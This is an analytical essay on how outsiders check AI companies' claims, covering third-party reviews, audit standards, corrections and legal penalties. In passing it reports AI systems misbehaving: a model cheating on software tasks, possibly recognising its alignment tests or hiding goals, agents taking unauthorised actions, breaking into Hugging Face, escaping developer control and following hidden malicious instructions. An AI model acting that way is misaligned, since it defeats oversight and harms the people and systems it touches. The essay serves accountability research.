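Whether a developer's figure is higher or lower than an outsider's may depend on which result the company would prefer. On FrontierMath, where a high score is good publicity, OpenAI's figure was higher than Epoch's. On tests of dangerous ability, where a low score is more convenient, the developer's figure was sometimes lower, as in Stein-Perlman's examples from Anthropic and Meta. Three cases can't establish a general pattern, especially as Stein-Perlman cherry-picked two of them. All three also fit a more innocent explanation, that people try harder on tests where they want a high score.

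An outside score is most useful when the tester reports enough to explain any difference from the developer's score. The tester should first match the developer's model version, questions and settings, then change one at a time. Epoch could only list possible reasons why its o3 score differed from OpenAI's because it did not have the December model or OpenAI's supporting software.

### Outside reviews of closed models

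For the leading closed models, outsiders depend on arrangements with the developer.

| Review | Access | Time | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to questions | Three weeks | None | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| UK AISI on unreleased models | Early access that companies grant voluntarily | Varies | Public money | Often as a section of the company's system card |
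| CAISI, the US government's institute, on DeepSeek (2025) | Public weights | No limit from the developer | Public money | CAISI decided |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on each other's models (2025) | Developer interfaces, with some safeguards off | About a month | None disclosed | Each published its own results |

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, should not be called audits. The testers had too little access for a proper evaluation and no right to tell the public what they found.

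METR (2025) says Anthropic was giving it unredacted drafts of a risk report by October 2025. The clearest account of how such a review works is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR received the report on February 11 and asked more than two dozen follow-up questions. It sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25 and finished on March 4, after Anthropic had revised the report.

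METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objections were that Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model recognised its alignment tests, and that Anthropic's evidence that the model's abilities were limited came mainly from a small survey of its own employees, which METR thought might miss worrying new abilities. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

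Anthropic told METR privately that experiments on the model's skill at carrying out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the true performance was probably lower than reported. The report did not mention this, and readers know about it only because Anthropic let METR mention it. Although the error made the model look more dangerous than it was, METR became slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments.

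The review also led Anthropic to revise the report, after which METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommends the earlier one, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Readers can therefore see which problems the report had before an outsider pointed them out.

Even so, METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's evidence rather than repeating its tests. It used some of its own measurements, including one in which Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on long software tasks, but it had not collected them for the review. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a review before release would not have had.

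In May, METR (2026) published a second review, which covered the section on automated AI research in another Anthropic risk report. Such reviews are still voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

Government institutes have public funding, and some can use secret information about weapons when testing a model. The international network behind the NAAIMES guidance for third-party evaluators has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. The UK institute's work on unreleased models has produced important findings, such as that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's internet-connected test, but the institute relies on companies for early access.

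CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because their weights are public. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI is a US government body and has an interest in a result that favors American models, but other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the test.

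In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, also opened a voluntary programme in which developers submit models to a closed environment and NIST tests them on unseen data (NIST, 2026). Because this replication uses new questions, it largely removes the worry that a model has memorised the answers.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic concluded that o3 was as well aligned as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies published results that favoured a competitor in some respects, which makes the results more believable. But competitors can't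 replace independent testers, since each has a commercial interest in the outcome and either can end the exchange.

### Standards for outside evaluators

Reviews differ so much that readers need to know the terms of each one. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes disclosing, for every outside evaluation, how the company selected the evaluators, what they were paid, their conflicts of interest, their level of access, and the time and computing power they had. These facts would fit on a page, and METR's review already includes several of them.

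The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent testing organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* page advertised the network's launch event as the release of a new standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Pointing to a standard shared by its peers can help an evaluator refuse bad terms, but the standard can't make a company offer good ones.

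Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and the way it makes safety decisions. They would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. Each audit would state one of four assurance levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all leading developers.
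- AAL-2 requires more private information and relies less on the company's word. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

An audit would also list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and would expire when they no longer applied. That suits AI better than an annual certificate because companies change their models often. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

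Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a rule requiring audits. Even so, they make a convincing case that a company which grants private access can heavily influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public learns.

The companies are more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, says third-party assessment can confirm or supplement a company's own work "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when a check is appropriate. The EU's code of practice likewise calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means.

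### Secrecy, cost and dependence

Companies have good reasons to keep private some information, such as trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. METR examined all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm, while the public would learn little more about the risk. Having someone outside the company check what is missing is a sensible way to handle secrets.

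A veto is harder to justify. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of which are critical, and blocks three of those four. The public sees seven accurate reviews, only one of them critical. This is the same bias as publishing only the best of several benchmark scores. In METR's case, Anthropic's publication review led to only one change, a vaguer wording of a minor point. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Any company that keeps a veto should at least give reviewers that permission. METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future agreements.

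Cost is a growing problem for independent testers of leading models. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run their everyday tests on all the models they follow for less than $50, but they report much higher costs for other benchmarks. Running a set of nine agent benchmarks once on nine models cost $40,000, and testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 at its most efficient setting. They also cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models grows 3- to 18-fold each year. Because halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, independent testers often have to choose between covering many models and measuring a few precisely.

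Many outside testers accept free access to models from the developers. METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. This is much better than a fee that depends on the result, but a company could still withdraw access from a critic.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. So even a well-funded evaluator has worked without the developer mainly on models with public weights.

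Several proposals aim to weaken this dependence. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Evaluators would then not depend on fees from the companies they test. But if the Forum, which is the companies' own association, controlled the fund, evaluators would still have reason to avoid offending the industry as a whole. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds the useful conditions that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. It also proposes that independent bodies run every benchmark a company reports at release, including private ones, which companies would hand over.

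Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. That would help outsiders who have no agreement with the developer and can now lose their accounts for trying attacks that the developer claims will fail.

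## Correcting false claims and penalising them

A medical researcher who finds an error in a published trial can write to the journal's editor. AI companies publish their own announcements, so an outsider whose test contradicts one can only write to the company. The procedure therefore has to work even if the company doesn't answer:

1. Notice: the tester sends the developer the exact sentence in dispute, the model version, the test materials and the result.
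2. Reply: the developer has a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, to accept the result, dispute it with evidence or supply a setting that the tester lacked.
3. Correction: if the claim was wrong, the developer adds a dated note at the top of the original announcement with the old wording, the new wording and the reason.
4. Log: someone other than the developer publishes the notice, the reply and the outcome, and lists notices that got no answer.

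The organisation that made the mistake shouldn't keep the log, since medical journals printed fewer than half of COMPare's letters. The log should list unresolved disputes as unresolved, because the tester may be wrong. A tester who has found a way around a safety filter should keep the details private until the company has fixed the filter.

### Corrections so far

Companies have corrected clerical errors fastest. Anthropic's June 2026 system card had a change log within two days, and OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores after 19 days. Corrections that changed a claim's meaning took longer. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the hacking incidents after about six weeks. Guide Labs first claimed that training data "drove" an output, and took 108 days to change this to say that the output resembles that data.

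These corrections were also easy to miss. Anthropic's log is part of a 319-page document, and Guide Labs put its better wording in a separate report, where people who read only the February post won't see it.

News organisations handle corrections better. *Fortune* revised its article on a disputed release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the day it was published. A dated note at the end lists the changes: a new headline, an earlier mention of OpenAI's denial and a clarification of what OpenAI had meant. An AI company could correct a benchmark score in the same way with almost no effort.

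### Evidence for product claims

No US law requires a company to correct an announcement just because an outsider has refuted it. The broadest relevant law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and expects companies to have evidence for a claim when they make it, so the FTC can act against an unsupported claim without proving it false.

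Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had been tuned only for academic writing, while customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. It correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, so the comparison depends on how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing, which the FTC's analysis doesn't report.

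Under the final order, Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. The proposed order would also have required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Guide Labs would not have met that requirement, since it published its evidence on safety training 24 days after the claim.

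The case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, covered several claims. The details come from the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) and an attached statement by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson.

| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the 100 best algorithms that NIST had tested |
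| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on about 100,000 |
| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed substantially by sex and race |
| Photos and videos cannot fool it | Not enough evidence |

The first allegation was possible because NIST had already compared the industry's products on the same test. IntelliVision now needs competent and reliable testing to support such claims. The proposed order also required it to record the date, method and data of every test, along with anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results", which makes it harder for the company to publish only its good results.

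Ferguson's statement addresses undefined terms, which are a problem in many AI announcements. He did not think the FTC should decide what "bias" means, but he thought IntelliVision needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation because it had used the word without defining it.

This standard would require OpenAI to have evidence for each meaning a customer could reasonably give "aligned" in its phrase "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". One such meaning is that people can monitor the model, which is harder with Astra than with its predecessor. Guide Labs would need the same evidence for "inherently interpretable". Both companies could reply that US law tolerates puffery, meaning vague boasts that no sensible buyer relies on. Ferguson was also writing only for himself, though he cited FTC policies from 1984.

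States have similar laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces must either explain its metrics clearly or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate was accurate.

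The rate would have been expensive to prove. Suppose it means errors per summary, and reviewers check *n* summaries without finding a severe one. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need

$$(1 - 0.00001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \text{about } 300{,}000$$

Reviewing 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had enough summaries to review, having generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But the calculation changes if the rate counts errors per sentence or per word, so requiring a definition was a sensible minimum.

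These consumer laws can apply to all four kinds of claim in a release announcement, if the claim matters to customers. The claims in the three cases are most like benchmark claims. No regulator appears to have brought a case over interpretability or steering claims. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. Outsiders cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can send the FTC their results.

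### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, or about how the company manages that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

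The law therefore covers only some safety claims. It could also cover an interpretability claim if a company said, for example, that its internal monitoring would catch a model planning a cyberattack. It does not cover claims of benchmark parity. It does not cover Steerling-8B at all, because a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 1,500 times as many as Steerling-8B used. Outsiders often can't tell whether a larger model is covered, because the leading laboratories rarely disclose training compute.

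Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company may lawfully report that none were. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither California nor New York kept a proposal for compulsory outside audits.

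Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The first public allegation under the law came within six weeks. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which the company didn't appear to have. Nolan reports that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report.

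OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxies. The two sides disagreed about the rule as well as the result, so an outsider couldn't settle the matter by testing the model. OpenAI published the clarification with the release, which was too late to remove the suspicion that it had chosen the reading that suited the company.

If the Midas Project is right, the good-faith exemption may not help OpenAI, because it protects statements and the duty to comply with the framework is a separate part of the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and OpenAI does not appear to have received a penalty over this release.

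### The lawsuit over OpenAI's safety assurances

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident in itself only if someone dies or is injured. By August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

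California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

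If Bonta wins on this point, companies will need evidence for their claims about their testing as well as their claims about their models. An attorney general can also subpoena internal records that no outside tester could see, though this has had limited success so far. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but otherwise supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages.

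Florida sued OpenAI in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Since amendments in March 2026, its ban on false statements has been much the same as SB 53's, so it covers the same safety claims. The main difference is in oversight. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will monitor compliance and can write detailed rules. The office could, for example, try to require companies to publish what result would have changed a safety conclusion. Large developers will pay for the office. The federal government may challenge both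 states' laws because, under a presidential order, agencies must oppose state rules they consider too burdensome.

The EU's code of practice requires more. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that has signed it must send the European Commission's AI Office a model report before releasing one of the most capable models. The report must justify the release and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests. Reed and colleagues found both kinds of information missing from the three company reports they scored. The company must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

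The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only where it is needed to deal with the risks. The code therefore lets a government check safety claims but gives other outsiders little information for checking them.

| Law | Claims it reaches | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | All four kinds, if they matter to customers | FTC | Usually an order first; fines for breaking it |
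| Texas consumer law | All four kinds, if they matter to customers | Texas attorney general | $10,000 per violation |
| SB 53 | Safety, for catastrophic risks only | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety, for catastrophic risks only | New York attorney general, with the new office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Safety, for the most capable models | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

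Congress has not passed an equivalent law. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is still a discussion draft.

### Do penalties make companies say less?

Penalties are supposed to make false claims unprofitable. Let *G* be what a company gains from exaggerating, *p* the chance that a regulator catches it and *F* the fine. If the company cares only about money, it exaggerates when

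$$G > pF$$

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and any exaggeration worth more than that is profitable on average. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, and a lawsuit's effect on customers and investors may matter more.

The objection is that a company can avoid the fine by keeping quiet. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk. Let *b* be what an honest company gains from disclosing a fact, *q* the chance that a regulator wrongly treats the disclosure as misleading and *S* the expected penalty for staying silent. The company discloses when

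$$b + S > qF$$

A larger fine discourages both exaggeration and honest disclosure. Better checking avoids this drawback because it makes false claims more likely to be caught and true ones less likely to be punished.

SB 53 partly addresses the objection by making some disclosure compulsory and protecting good-faith statements. But it requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company that publishes hundreds of pages of detail takes on legal risk that a company with a two-page summary avoids.

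There is little evidence that penalties have made developers disclose less. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies directly for information, then fell to about 40 in late 2025. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so its penalties are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall. The averages are also hard to compare because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies. Still, the index shows that disclosure can drop sharply without new fines, which weakens the case for leaving it voluntary.

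Anthropic published its June card five months after SB 53 took effect and included results that made its model look worse than the previous one. That counts against the idea that the law has stopped companies from publishing such results, though one company's card can't show what others left out.

Companies are more likely to respond by choosing vaguer words. Investigators challenged Pieces over a precise number, and they would have had less to test if a rival had merely called its software "highly accurate". Ferguson's approach would remove that advantage by making a company prove every reasonable meaning of a vague claim. If courts instead treat vague claims as puffery, penalties will push companies towards the claims that are hardest to check.

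Regulators could also treat a prompt, visible correction after a notice as a sign of good faith, and reserve the largest fines for companies that repeat a claim after receiving evidence against it. SB 53 already allows for this, because repeating a statement is harder to defend as reasonable once a public log records when the company learned of the contrary result.
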